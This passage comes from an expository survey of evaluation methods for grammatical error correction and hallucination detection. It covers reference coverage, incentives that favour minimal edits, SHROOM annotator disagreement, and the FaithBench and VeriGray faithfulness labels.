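A perfect corrector has t = 1, so its measured accuracy equals the coverage. Choshen and Abend found that this coverage is only about 0.5 even with twenty references, and that another reference would add just 0.004. The averages in the table roughly reproduce this result, giving 0.47 for twenty references, of which 0.37 comes from corrections that at least one person in ten would write.

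F0.5 gives partial credit, but a good corrector still loses around half of the available points when scored against two references, the number in a widely used benchmark. Choshen and Abend simulated a test of 1,312 sentences in which the "system" gave answers drawn from the human corrections. With two references, this perfect corrector scored 0.42. The exact score depends on who writes the corrections. Bryant and Ng's annotators, who corrected whole essays and had detailed instructions, averaged 0.57 when scored against two of their colleagues.

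### Why it can pay to leave an error alone

If low coverage lowered every system's score by the same proportion, it would do little harm to comparisons. Choshen and Abend argue that it also rewards systems for correcting less. Suppose a system has found a phrase that looks wrong. Let p_detect be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, p_correct the probability that the system's best replacement is valid, and p_coverage the probability that a valid replacement is among the references. A system that leaves the phrase alone gets credit only if the phrase was fine, which has probability 1 − p_detect. A system that changes it gets credit with probability p_correct × p_coverage. Leaving it alone therefore pays when

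p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

With p_correct = 0.6, p_coverage = 0.3 and p_detect = 0.8, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.20. The system therefore scores slightly better by keeping the original phrase, even though that phrase is 80% likely to be wrong and the replacement is three times as likely to be valid. The change becomes worthwhile only when coverage exceeds one third. A score such as F0.5 raises this threshold, because it penalises a rejected correction more than a missed error.

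Systems at the time did correct much less than people. In one annotator's references, 36 sentences had six changed words, while no system changed six words in more than five sentences. The gap also depended on the type of error. For each type, Choshen and Abend divided the average number of corrections that systems made by the number in the references:

| Type of error | Systems' corrections as a share of the references' |
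|---|---|
| Singular or plural noun | 96% |
| Articles and other determiners | 67% |
| Prepositions | 33% |
| Choice of noun | 28% |
| Choice of verb | 15% |

A plural error usually has one fix, whereas a badly chosen verb may have many good replacements, so the references include the smallest share of valid corrections for the kinds of errors that systems corrected least. But choosing a verb is also harder than adding an "s", and that difficulty alone could explain much of the pattern. Choshen and Abend accept that low coverage may not be the cause, but argue that the scores would still give developers little reason to fix the problem.

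A further experiment separates the two explanations better. The researchers took one system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against the references. As they increased the number of references from one to ten, the chosen candidates changed more words. The system's ability was the same throughout, so scoring against few references must have favoured smaller changes. The experiment doesn't show how much a system trained on more references would change the sentences.

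### Dividing by the human score

Bryant and Ng had suggested a simpler remedy. They scored each annotator against every combination of the others, and proposed dividing a system's score by the human average for the same number of references. These are some of the F0.5 scores, out of 100, for people and for the best system in a 2014 competition:

| References | Average person | Best system | System as a share of human score |
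|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 61% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 72% |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 74% |

It makes sense to give a person's correction full marks, as Choshen and Abend agree, but dividing by the human score removes only part of the effect of having few references. The system's outputs are the same in every row, yet its share of the human score rises from 61% to 74%.

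The more serious objection is that the bias differs by type of error, so no constant can correct it. In Bryant and Ng's own data, annotators scored against nine references got almost 90 on noun number and subject-verb agreement, but far less on word choice. Suppose one system makes 100 valid corrections to plurals, of which the references contain 90, and another makes 100 valid corrections to word choice, of which the references contain 30. The first system will appear three times as good as the second, and dividing both results by the same human score leaves that ratio unchanged.

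Systems can also score higher than humans. Choshen and Abend noted that two systems from 2016 had already beaten their perfect corrector's 0.42. Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged higher, at 0.57, but current models beat that too. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, report a score of 67.1 for Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro on the same essays with two references, or 118% of the human average. The comparison is rough, since Bryant and Ng averaged over all pairs of annotators and the benchmark uses one particular pair. A score above 100% could mean that the model corrects better than people, or that it is better at making the kinds of change that the references contain.

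### Language models and fluent rewrites

Unlike the older systems, language models asked simply to fix the errors in a sentence tend to rewrite it, replacing words that were already correct and smoothing the phrasing. Researchers call this overcorrection. Many still measure progress by F0.5 against references, mainly on the essays described above and a second benchmark, BEA-2019, so they look for ways to make the models change less.

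Karpo and Chernodub tested seven models. Telling them to make minimal edits raised F0.5 for six and left it almost unchanged for the other, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, matched about two fifths fewer of the reference corrections, with recall falling from 46.9 to 27.6, yet its F0.5 rose from 45.6 to 46.7. The researchers then had an AI agent refine the instructions and keep only revisions that raised F0.5. For the commercial models, this process rejected most of the revisions meant to catch more errors. With the best instructions, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 78.3 on BEA-2019, about 22 points higher than with a plain request.

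Sending many sentences at once had a similar effect. When Qwen3-8B received 120 sentences instead of one, the share it left unchanged rose from 44% to 81%. Precision also rose, but a measure of fluency fell, and Karpo and Chernodub concluded that the models were leaving more awkward phrasing uncorrected. This looks much like the behavior encouraged by the incentive Choshen and Abend described, although some of the edits the models skipped were surely unnecessary.

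Minimal edits are useful for learners, because a learner who gets back a completely rewritten sentence may not see what was wrong with the original, and the rewrite may no longer say what they meant. When the goal is to help learners, an evaluation should penalise changes to text that was already correct. But an edit that doesn't match the reference can also be a valid fix for a real error, and F0.5 treats the two alike. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates them by checking every unmatched edit with an automatic judge. Edits the judge labels valid count as correct, and the metric can give the rest different penalties depending on whether the original text contained an error.

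When people compare whole corrections, they often prefer the fluent ones. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, had three native speakers rank the outputs of 12 systems, the uncorrected text and two sets of human corrections. Fluent human rewrites came first and the language model GPT-3.5 second, both ahead of minimal corrections by experts. The researchers compared these rankings with scores from ERRANT, the standard program for computing F0.5 on BEA-2019. Across 12 systems, excluding GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.70. Adding GPT-3.5 and the fluent human rewrites lowered it to −0.50, because two of the outputs that people liked best scored poorly. Using additional references, including fluent ones, raised it only to −0.46.

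The penalty persists in 2026. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) used the same human judgements to examine pairs in which one correction came from a source that rewrites freely and the other from a traditional system. ERRANT's ranking matched the human one in only 39.8% of these pairs. A language model judging without references matched it in 71.9%, and a scoring model that Ryu and colleagues trained for the purpose matched it in 73.3%. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) acknowledges that some measures without references agree better with people, but still uses ERRANT because it is unclear how those measures respond to overcorrection.

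Even a model trained to imitate the references loses credit for good answers. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on corrected learner essays and examined 1,730 of its corrections that differed from the reference. Two other language models judged them, and two people settled their disagreements. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 35.6% of cases and the reference in 26.2%, and rated the two equally valid in 38.2%. If the same proportions applied to a system with a measured precision of 70%, counting the better and equally valid corrections as right would raise its precision to about 92%. That estimate may be too high, since language-model judges could favour text written by another language model, and a correction can be better than a poor reference without being right.

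Annotators can also write the reference after seeing the system's output, changing only what is still wrong, so a valid rewrite needs no changes and gets full marks. Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, found that scores were 20 to 40 points higher with such references than in standard evaluations. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023) also recommends studying how people edit the outputs. But annotators who start from a system's sentence may accept doubtful wording that they would never have written, so part of the increase could be due to leniency. Annotators must also repeat the work for every system, as with error marking in translation.

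Judging outputs directly doesn't remove disagreement either. Ryu and colleagues trained their scoring model on pairs of corrections for which three language-model judges had all preferred the same one. They showed 50 of these pairs to four people, who could choose either correction or call the pair difficult. At least three of the four people agreed on only 31 pairs, and in seven of those they disagreed with the judges.

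## Yes-or-no hallucination labels from five annotators

Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, gave references to human annotators instead of a scoring program. They had five people label each of 4,000 outputs from language systems for hallucination, which here means that an output contains information its reference doesn't support. They then invited teams to build programs that predict the labels, in a competition called SHROOM.

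### One question for every output

The collection had 1,500 translations into English, 1,500 dictionary definitions and 1,000 paraphrases. For each definition, a system received a sentence and had to explain one word in it. Annotators saw the output, the reference and some context about the task, and answered one question: "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?" They could add a comment, but the answer had to be yes or no. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and needed no qualification beyond fluent English.

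The question covers only one kind of error. Under the guidelines, an output is a hallucination if it adds something that isn't in the reference, but not if it only leaves something out. "The study of trees" counts as a hallucination when the reference is "The worship of trees". If the reference is "I can't do it alone. You have to help me", the output "I can't do it alone" doesn't count as one, even though omitting the second sentence makes it a poor translation. An output can therefore pass this test without belonging to the set of valid outputs.

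Mickus and colleagues chose two labels "for ease of dataset construction". They collected five answers per item because earlier research had found little consensus on questions of meaning, and they took the majority as the gold label. They left out summarisation and similar tasks, where an output can be checked only against the source, because annotation difficulties would have made the labels unreliable. Length was probably one difficulty, since the references in SHROOM were mostly short, while someone annotating a summary would have to search a whole document for evidence.

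The texts are also short enough that the five fastest annotators each finished 20 items in under 3.5 minutes, or about ten seconds per item. The organisers reviewed all 100 of their answers, along with 100 from five annotators picked at random, and judged every one sound because they could reconstruct a reason for it. This check should expose random clicking, because it would be hard to defend calling "The study of trees" a supported version of "The worship of trees". It is much less likely to expose hasty decisions on borderline items, because there are reasons for either answer.

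### Three votes against two

The annotators split 3–2 on 29% to 32% of items, depending on the part of the collection. If hallucinations were easy to recognise, nearly all votes would be 5–0 or 4–1.

One of these items is a definition of "j" as used in "I stepped outside to smoke myself a j". The reference is "A marijuana cigarette" and the system's output was "A cigarette". Three annotators called it a hallucination and two did not. If "cigarette" covers anything rolled in paper and smoked, the output only leaves out a detail and should pass. If the word means a tobacco cigarette by default, the output is false. Mickus and colleagues consider both readings reasonable, so the disagreement is human label variation rather than a mistake. On either reading the definition is bad because it omits marijuana, which distinguishes a "j" from other cigarettes, but the annotators weren't asked about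 that.

The 30% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary outputs, because the organisers selected and generated outputs in ways that should produce plenty of borderline cases. They picked some of the translations to cover several levels of similarity to the reference. For one set of paraphrases, they generated 50 candidates per sentence and kept the least similar. For another, they made the system write longer sentences to provoke hallucinations.

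### Two ways to score a prediction

The gold label for the cigarette item is "hallucination", as if all five annotators had agreed. To use the split as well, the organisers asked teams for both a label and a probability of hallucination, and calculated two scores. Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's label matches the majority. The other score is the Spearman correlation between the system's probabilities and the share of annotators who voted "hallucination". It depends only on how closely the two orderings of the items match.

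Suppose three systems rate four items, and each labels an item a hallucination when its probability exceeds 0.5.

| Votes for "hallucination" | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **Accuracy** | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| **Correlation** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

C has perfect accuracy because it picks the majority label for every item, but it is more confident about the item that divided the annotators than about the unanimous one, which lowers its correlation. A and B both have a correlation of 1.0, although A is 98% sure about a 3–2 vote and B misses both hallucinations. Mickus and colleagues call this correlation "calibration", but a system can score 1.0 even if none of its probabilities are close to the actual vote shares.

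The organisers ranked teams by accuracy and used the correlation only to break ties, so the majority vote was the main target. Teams that did well on one score usually did well on the other. Skoltech was an exception, with accuracy below the baseline at 68.4% but a correlation of 0.67, about the same as teams that were ten points more accurate. Some participants treated the scores as separate targets. Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, trained the same model twice, once on the majority labels and once on the vote shares.

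The competition had two tracks of 1,500 test items each. Teams knew which model had written each output, and could examine that model, in only one track. The baseline used Mistral-7B, a small open language model, to answer whether the context supported each output.

| | Accuracy, model unknown | Correlation, model unknown | Accuracy, model known | Correlation, model known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not hallucination" | 59.3% | – | 63.3% | – |
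| Baseline | 69.7% | 0.40 | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Most accurate team | 84.7% | 0.77 | 81.3% | 0.70 |

Knowing the model seems to have helped little, since few teams used the extra information.

### Did the best systems guess on the hard items?

Mickus and colleagues noticed that the best accuracy was close to what a system would get by labelling every clear item correctly and tossing a coin for the rest. About 70% of items had at most one dissenting vote and about 30% split 3–2, so

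0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 50% = 85%

Other combinations of accuracy on the clear and split items fit equally well, despite the striking match with 84.7%. A system that got 95% of the clear items and 62% of the split ones right would also score 85%, as would one with 90% and 73%. The organisers say only that the scores are "consistent with" guessing, and the total can't support a stronger claim.

The errors of an actual system are better evidence. Grigoriadou and colleagues grouped the mistakes of their best system, which was 78% to 80% accurate, by how many of the five annotators had called each item a hallucination. The mistakes peaked at three votes, which supports the view that close votes were the hard cases. But random guessing on the split items would produce errors on only about 15% of all items, and this system got at least 20% wrong, so it probably made mistakes on clear items too. The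 peak at three votes rather than two also suggests that the system tended to label close cases "not hallucination" instead of guessing at random.

### How much of the splitting was chance?

Some 3–2 votes could come from careless annotators rather than difficult items. Suppose every item has one right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. A 3–2 vote occurs when exactly two or exactly three of the five are wrong, and there are ten ways to choose them, so

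P(3–2) = 10e²(1 − e)³ + 10e³(1 − e)² = 10e²(1 − e)²

If five annotators each make independent errors on 5% of items, they split three to two on only about 2% of items. The share of split items rises to 8% at an error rate of 10%, and reaches 30% at an error rate of about 22%.

An error rate that high is hard to reconcile with the quality check. About 45 of the 200 answers that the organisers reviewed should have been wrong, yet they found none that they couldn't defend. That gap is large even if the check was lenient. The pattern of votes doesn't fit well either. At a 22% error rate, an item without a hallucination would get one mistaken "hallucination" vote 41% of the time and none only 28% of the time. Mickus and colleagues report that items became rarer as the share of "hallucination" votes rose, which suggests that items with no such votes were more common than items with one.

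Carelessness alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But chance also affects who is on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators would call the cigarette a hallucination, a majority of a new panel of five would disagree with them about 32% of the time. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that a larger panel might have produced clearer majorities.

Chance can also hide disagreement. When people are evenly divided on an item, five votes will still come out 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases, making the item look clear. This matters for the 85% calculation because no system can predict which answer will win such a vote. Each of the following assumptions would produce 3–2 splits on 30% of items. The right-hand column gives the expected accuracy of a system that always chooses the answer most people would give.

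| Assumption | Best expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every item has one right answer, and annotators err 22.3% of the time | 92% |
| 68% of items divide people 70–30, and the rest are clear | 89% |
| 52% of items divide people 60–40, and the rest are clear | 83% |
| 48% of items divide people evenly, and the rest are clear | 76% |

The winning score of 84.7% rules out the last row, so most of the disputed items must have had a more popular answer that a good system could find. The 60–40 row remains possible, because a score on 1,500 items is uncertain by nearly two points either way. In that case the winner had already reached the limit. If 70–30 is closer to the truth, the winner was still about four points short. Determining which is right would require more than five annotators on the same items.

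The vote share shows how close a vote was, so it is a better target than the majority for an item like the cigarette. But it has the same weakness as the majority, because with only five votes, a single item's share is a very rough estimate. Three votes out of five are compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of people choosing "hallucination".

### Marking the words instead of the whole output

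The 2025 edition, Mu-SHROOM, replaced the yes-or-no label with marked spans and extended the competition to 14 languages (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). The organisers wrote questions that a Wikipedia page could answer, collected answers from 38 language models, and picked ones that seemed to contain hallucinations. At least three annotators per answer then highlighted whatever Wikipedia didn't support. They had to mark the fewest characters that someone would need to change or delete to correct the answer.

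Marked spans show where the problem is, but annotators can then also disagree about where it starts and ends. Suppose the dentist's message from the first section is the reference, and a system writes "Your check-up next Thursday is now at 11:00". Two annotators mark "Thursday", which has eight characters, and a third marks "next Thursday", which has 13. Mu-SHROOM measures agreement by taking all the characters that anyone marked and averaging the share of them that each annotator marked. Here that is (8/13 + 13/13 + 8/13) / 3 = 0.74, even though all three found the same error.

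These are some of the figures for the test answers. The last column shows the overlap between the characters the winning system marked and those that more than half of the annotators marked. Overlap is the number of characters in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Language | Annotators per answer | Agreement | Winner's overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Catalan | 3 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
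| Czech | 3 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Chinese | up to 6 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Spanish | 6 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| English | up to 12 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The three languages with the most annotators have the lowest agreement figures, partly because of how agreement is measured. The measure counts only characters that at least one annotator marked, so the lowest possible agreement is 1/3 with three annotators and 1/12 with twelve. Vázquez and colleagues confirmed that the figures rise when they use fewer annotators per answer, though not enough to explain the whole gap. Working conditions may explain some of the rest. For most languages, the same three people labelled every answer after a briefing, whereas the English and Chinese annotators labelled about 20 answers each and had no briefing.

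Low agreement didn't necessarily mean low scores. The English winner did better than the Czech one, and within each language the correlation between annotators' agreement on an answer and systems' overlap scores for it was only 0.16 to 0.37. Rankings were also unstable. When the organisers resampled the Arabic test answers, the winning team stayed ahead of the runner-up in only 65% of the samples.

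As in 2024, the organisers ranked teams by agreement with the majority and also reported correlation with the vote shares, this time for each character. The choice of target mattered more than it had in 2024. The Spanish winner had an overlap of 0.53 but a correlation of 0.01. An English entry from the team HausaNLP had a correlation of 0.42 but an overlap of 0.03, which can happen when a system orders the characters sensibly but gives almost all of them probabilities below the cutoff.

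### Rewriting the answer

Some of the disagreement over spans disappears if annotators correct the text instead of highlighting it. For *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people rewrite the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM to make them factually correct, with help from either Google or GPT-4o. Four people rewrote each answer, and the researchers counted the deleted text as hallucination. Rewriting took about four minutes per answer.

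Liu and colleagues report an agreement of 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original highlighting, averaged over the pieces of each answer. The highlighting figure seems too low to be a simple agreement rate, because annotators marking text by coin toss would agree half the time. The calculation may have left out text that nobody marked.

Agreement was also higher with rewriting on a simpler measure. With highlighting, the text that all annotators marked was 15% of what at least half of them marked. With rewriting, it was 58%. But unanimity is easier to reach among four people than among six, and the rewriters had better search tools. They could also agree by deleting whole sentences. In one published example, a rewriter corrected a film's title and year and deleted the next sentence.

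### Later editions

The third edition, on scientific text, returned to yes-or-no labels. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) collected over 7,000 answers to questions about research papers in nine languages. The expert who wrote each question also judged whether the answers contained factual errors. Each answer received only one such judgement, so the data don't show which labels another expert would dispute.

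The 2026 edition again used marked spans, this time in answers to questions about images. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, used 20,000 texts in four languages and required systems to find and classify each error. The test set included 1,600 texts in which people had inserted errors. Annotators agreed more on these than on the models' own outputs, possibly because deliberate errors are easier to see. The best systems averaged 0.58 for correlation with the vote shares and 0.51 for overlap.

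The overlap score also uses a new definition of a hallucinated character. In 2025 more than half of the annotators had to mark the character, and in 2026 one is enough. In the dentist example, which has three annotators, a system that marks only "Thursday" would score 8/8 = 1.00 under the old rule and 8/13 = 0.62 under the new one.

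## Summaries: a third label for claims that need outside knowledge

Mickus and colleagues left summaries out of their competition because they doubted that people could label them reliably. A news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus illustrates one of the difficulties. The story says that in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he collected his sixth in 1986. A language model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will accept the summary, while one who doesn't will reject it, even though both have read carefully. If they can only answer yes or no, the label depends on what they know about golf.

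*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) uses this example to argue for a third label. The summary is factually correct, but whether it is faithful, meaning that it says only what its source supports, depends on how much outside knowledge a reader may use. Other true claims are plainly unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but contradicts the passage.

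### Benign and questionable hallucinations

Bao and colleagues had ten language models summarise the same 75 passages, which gave 750 summaries. They chose passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, because programs can already find the obvious errors. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every suspicious span and gave it one of three labels:

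| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unwanted | The passage contradicts the claim, or the claim has no support in the passage or in fact |
| Benign | The claim is clearly a hallucination, but knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or welcome it |
| Questionable | People may differ over whether the claim is a hallucination at all |

A summary with no marked spans counted as consistent.

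The definitions of the two middle labels depend on other people's reactions. An annotator who calls a claim benign has to guess whether a reader would welcome it, and one who calls it questionable has to predict that other annotators would disagree. Someone who has never heard of the green jacket can't easily do either, because the Masters claim will look unsupported.

In an earlier trial run on 30 summaries, many of the passages used European sports terms that the annotators didn't know, and others contradicted themselves. Bao and colleagues inspected all the passages and removed the problematic ones, probably along with some of the claims that the benign label was meant for.

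Two or three people then labelled each summary, first alone and then after discussing their differences. They were free to keep their original answers. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero. Discussion raised it considerably, and Bao and colleagues report these values of Krippendorff's alpha:

| Classes compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
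| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Bao and colleagues take the lower agreement figures as a sign that borderline cases are subjective and that the extra labels are needed, but vague definitions would lower agreement too. The comparison is also uneven because the first row leaves out both middle labels, and so presumably the hardest summaries. Bao and colleagues say that agreement on the two middle labels is low and that they need a better set of categories.

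### How the definition changes a model's rank

The middle labels do reveal something that a yes-or-no label would hide. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label of any span in it, and ranked the models by three definitions of a hallucination. These are some of the rates, with the rank among the ten models in brackets:

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
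| GPT-4o | 40% (1) | 53% (1) | 67% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2) | 53% (1) | 61% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% (3) | 55% (3) | 68% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (3) | 61% (4) | 83% (7) |
| Phi-3-mini | 65% (7) | 75% (7) | 80% (6) |
| Mistral-7B | 69% (9) | 77% (8) | 84% (8) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count, and falls to seventh if all hallucinations count. The worst fault in 21% of its summaries was benign, the highest share of any model. Someone who wants a helpful summary might therefore rate it level with Llama-3.1-70B, while someone who needs a summary with nothing added would rate Llama 15 points higher.

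With 75 summaries per model, the exact ranks mean little. In the last column, Claude is two summaries behind Phi-3-mini and one ahead of Mistral-7B. The gap of 11 summaries between Claude and Llama is harder to dismiss. All the rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the summaries were chosen to be difficult.

### One wrong sentence in a good summary

The strict rule is to take the worst sentence label, so a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Most older collections have only one yes-or-no label per summary, on the assumption that annotators applied this rule themselves. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested that assumption in *Averaging Bias*. They had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four collections, then combined the sentence labels by taking either the minimum or the mean. For a summary with two supported sentences and one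 unsupported one, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum.

In two of the collections, the labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models that judged the sentences. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. The clearest result came from the HaluEval collection, where the correlations for the strongest judge were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. But Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as HaluEval's annotator. If that is correct, this result can't show how people label summaries.

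A manual check of another collection, AggreFact-Other, is more convincing. Of the summaries labeled "faithful", 40% contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A reviewer examined 28 of these sentences and confirmed that 22 were unfaithful. If that rate holds throughout, about three in ten "faithful" summaries contain an error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that annotators of long texts form an overall impression instead of checking every sentence. A third label for whole summaries wouldn't fix this, because annotators still wouldn't judge the sentences they skip.

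### Ambiguous items in existing collections

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for doubtful labels in 1,749 items from 14 public collections. Each item has a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supports the statement. In one item, the answer depended on whether "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club. Both are names for Manchester United, and a language model treated them as equivalent, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably reject the statement.

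To avoid rereading everything, the researchers had four language models check each item. In 40% of cases, at least one model contradicted the original label. Three automatic judges then examined the models' reasoning, which left 344 items for people to inspect. Two of the researchers assessed each one, at about four minutes per item. If that figure is per person, the work took about 46 hours in total, whereas the whole set would have taken 233 hours.

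The two people initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so they rechecked 171 disagreements to correct any mistakes. They finally judged 159 items ambiguous and 117 mislabelled, and attributed the remaining 68 to errors by the language model. The original label was clearly right in only a fifth of the inspected items. However, the two people could see the models' reasoning, and a fluent argument may have persuaded them to doubt some correct labels.

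In the full set of 1,749, 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% were mislabelled. Both figures are probably underestimates, because nobody inspected the items on which the models had agreed with the label. The figures don't apply to the original collections, since Seo and colleagues had already discarded about 42% of the statements as too vague to verify.

The need for outside knowledge was the main cause of ambiguity in 20% of the ambiguous items. Another 38% lacked context, as when a document gives only part of a person's name and the statement gives all of it. Wording with several meanings accounted for 30%, and 10% involved numbers, such as whether "1000" is an acceptable version of "1000.3". A third label for outside knowledge would clearly help with the items that need it and perhaps with some that lack context, but the label wouldn't replace a rule about rounding.

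Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the tested systems. Each score below is the average of a system's performance on supported statements and its performance on unsupported ones. Random guessing would score around 50 if the two kinds were about equally common.

| System | Original labels | Cleaned labels | Ambiguous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
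| MiniCheck, a small specialised model | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine systems, and o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues rightly conclude that ambiguous and mislabelled items can distort comparisons, but their method may have distorted this one too. Human reviewers saw an item only if a large language model had contradicted its label, so every correction moved a label towards such a model's verdict. Systems that reason in similar ways would gain more from this than MiniCheck, which was trained differently.

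The same selection probably explains the strange scores in the last column. o1 scored 9.4, so it must have contradicted the original labels almost every time, as one would expect if the items were chosen because similar models had contradicted them. Seo and colleagues suspect that the collections follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, but inconsistent conventions alone should produce scores near those of a coin toss. Agreement between models is better evidence that the ambiguous items were hard, because it doesn't depend on the original labels. Claude and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear items and only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

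### A formal definition

For their own collection, VeriGray, Ding and colleagues wanted definitions that don't depend on what a reader would welcome. Let D be the source document, s a sentence in the summary, and E all knowledge of the outside world. The expression D ⊨ s means that s must be true if everything in D is true, and D ⊭ s means that this doesn't follow. D ∪ E is the document and the outside knowledge together, and ¬s is the denial of s. The dentist's message from the first section, which moves next Tuesday's check-up from 9:00 to 11:00, can illustrate the labels:

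| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of everything s describes | "Your check-up next Tuesday is now at 11:00" |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but D doesn't contain such an equivalent | "Your check-up is two hours later than planned" |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | "Your check-up is now at 8:00" |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | "Your check-up at the Mill Road practice is now at 11:00", if the practice is on Mill Road |
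| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | The same sentence, if the practice is somewhere else |

The last two rows contain the same sentence and source, so the choice of label depends only on a fact about the world. The label Fabricated covers both false claims and claims that nobody can confirm. A sentence without factual content, such as an offer to provide more details, gets the label No-Fact.

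The annotator applies these definitions as a decision tree. If the sentence states a fact, the annotator first checks whether the document supports it. If it does, the annotator then chooses between explicit and implicit support. If it doesn't, the annotator checks whether the document and outside knowledge together support the sentence. If they do, the sentence is Out-Dependent. If they don't, it is Contradicting or Fabricated.

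When a sentence has more than one plausible reading, the annotator goes through the tree once for each reading. If the results differ, the sentence is Ambiguous, and the record keeps all the labels. A later section covers a similar approach, letting annotators choose several options.

The definitions need two conditions to work. First, knowledge of language doesn't count as outside knowledge, because otherwise nearly every paraphrase would be Out-Dependent. Second, D and E must not contradict each other, because any statement follows logically from a contradiction. The passage about water with a smell contradicts the fact that water is odourless, so combining the two would make every sentence count as supported.

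The Out-Dependent label also covers two kinds of claim that a reader may want to distinguish. The Masters sentence interprets something in the article, while the Mill Road sentence adds new information. A strict editor might accept the first and delete the second, but both fit the definition equally well.

### Looking for evidence

Annotators could search Bing for outside knowledge. Whenever they chose Out-Dependent, they had to cite a reliable web page, such as a Wikipedia article or a report from a major news outlet, and the researchers saved the pages with the data. For an unfaithful sentence, annotators had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. This lets other people check the labels, which they can't do when an annotator simply calls a claim benign.

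The label for the green jacket now depends less on whether the annotator follows golf, since anyone can look it up, but it still depends on how thoroughly they search. An annotator who gives up too early will label an obscure but true claim Fabricated. Annotators must also decide how much a page proves. The page cited for the Masters sentence is about the Augusta National Golf Club, which hosts the tournament and whose members also wear green jackets. Strictly speaking, wearing one doesn't imply that Nicklaus won anything, so the annotators must have accepted what a sensible reader would conclude.

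Ding and colleagues found that the slowest part of annotation was locating the relevant passages in the source, so they built a tool to help. When an annotator selects a sentence in the summary, the tool uses a language model's attention weights to estimate which parts of the source the sentence comes from, and highlights them. Bao and colleagues had used a simpler tool that highlights source sentences with a similar meaning, because current models rephrase so freely that searching for the same words often fails.

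Such tools help most when the document contains the relevant evidence. An annotator still has to read the whole document to establish that it doesn't support a claim, and highlighting may lead them to read only the highlighted passages. If the tool misses the one line that supports or contradicts the claim, the annotator may miss it too.

### How the third label changes the headline figure

VeriGray reuses some of FaithBench's passages and summaries, without the old labels, and adds new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students labelled all 2,044 sentences. Ding and colleagues report this distribution:

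| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | 63% |
| Implicitly-Supported | 13% |
| Contradicting or Fabricated | 14% |
| Out-Dependent | 8% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |

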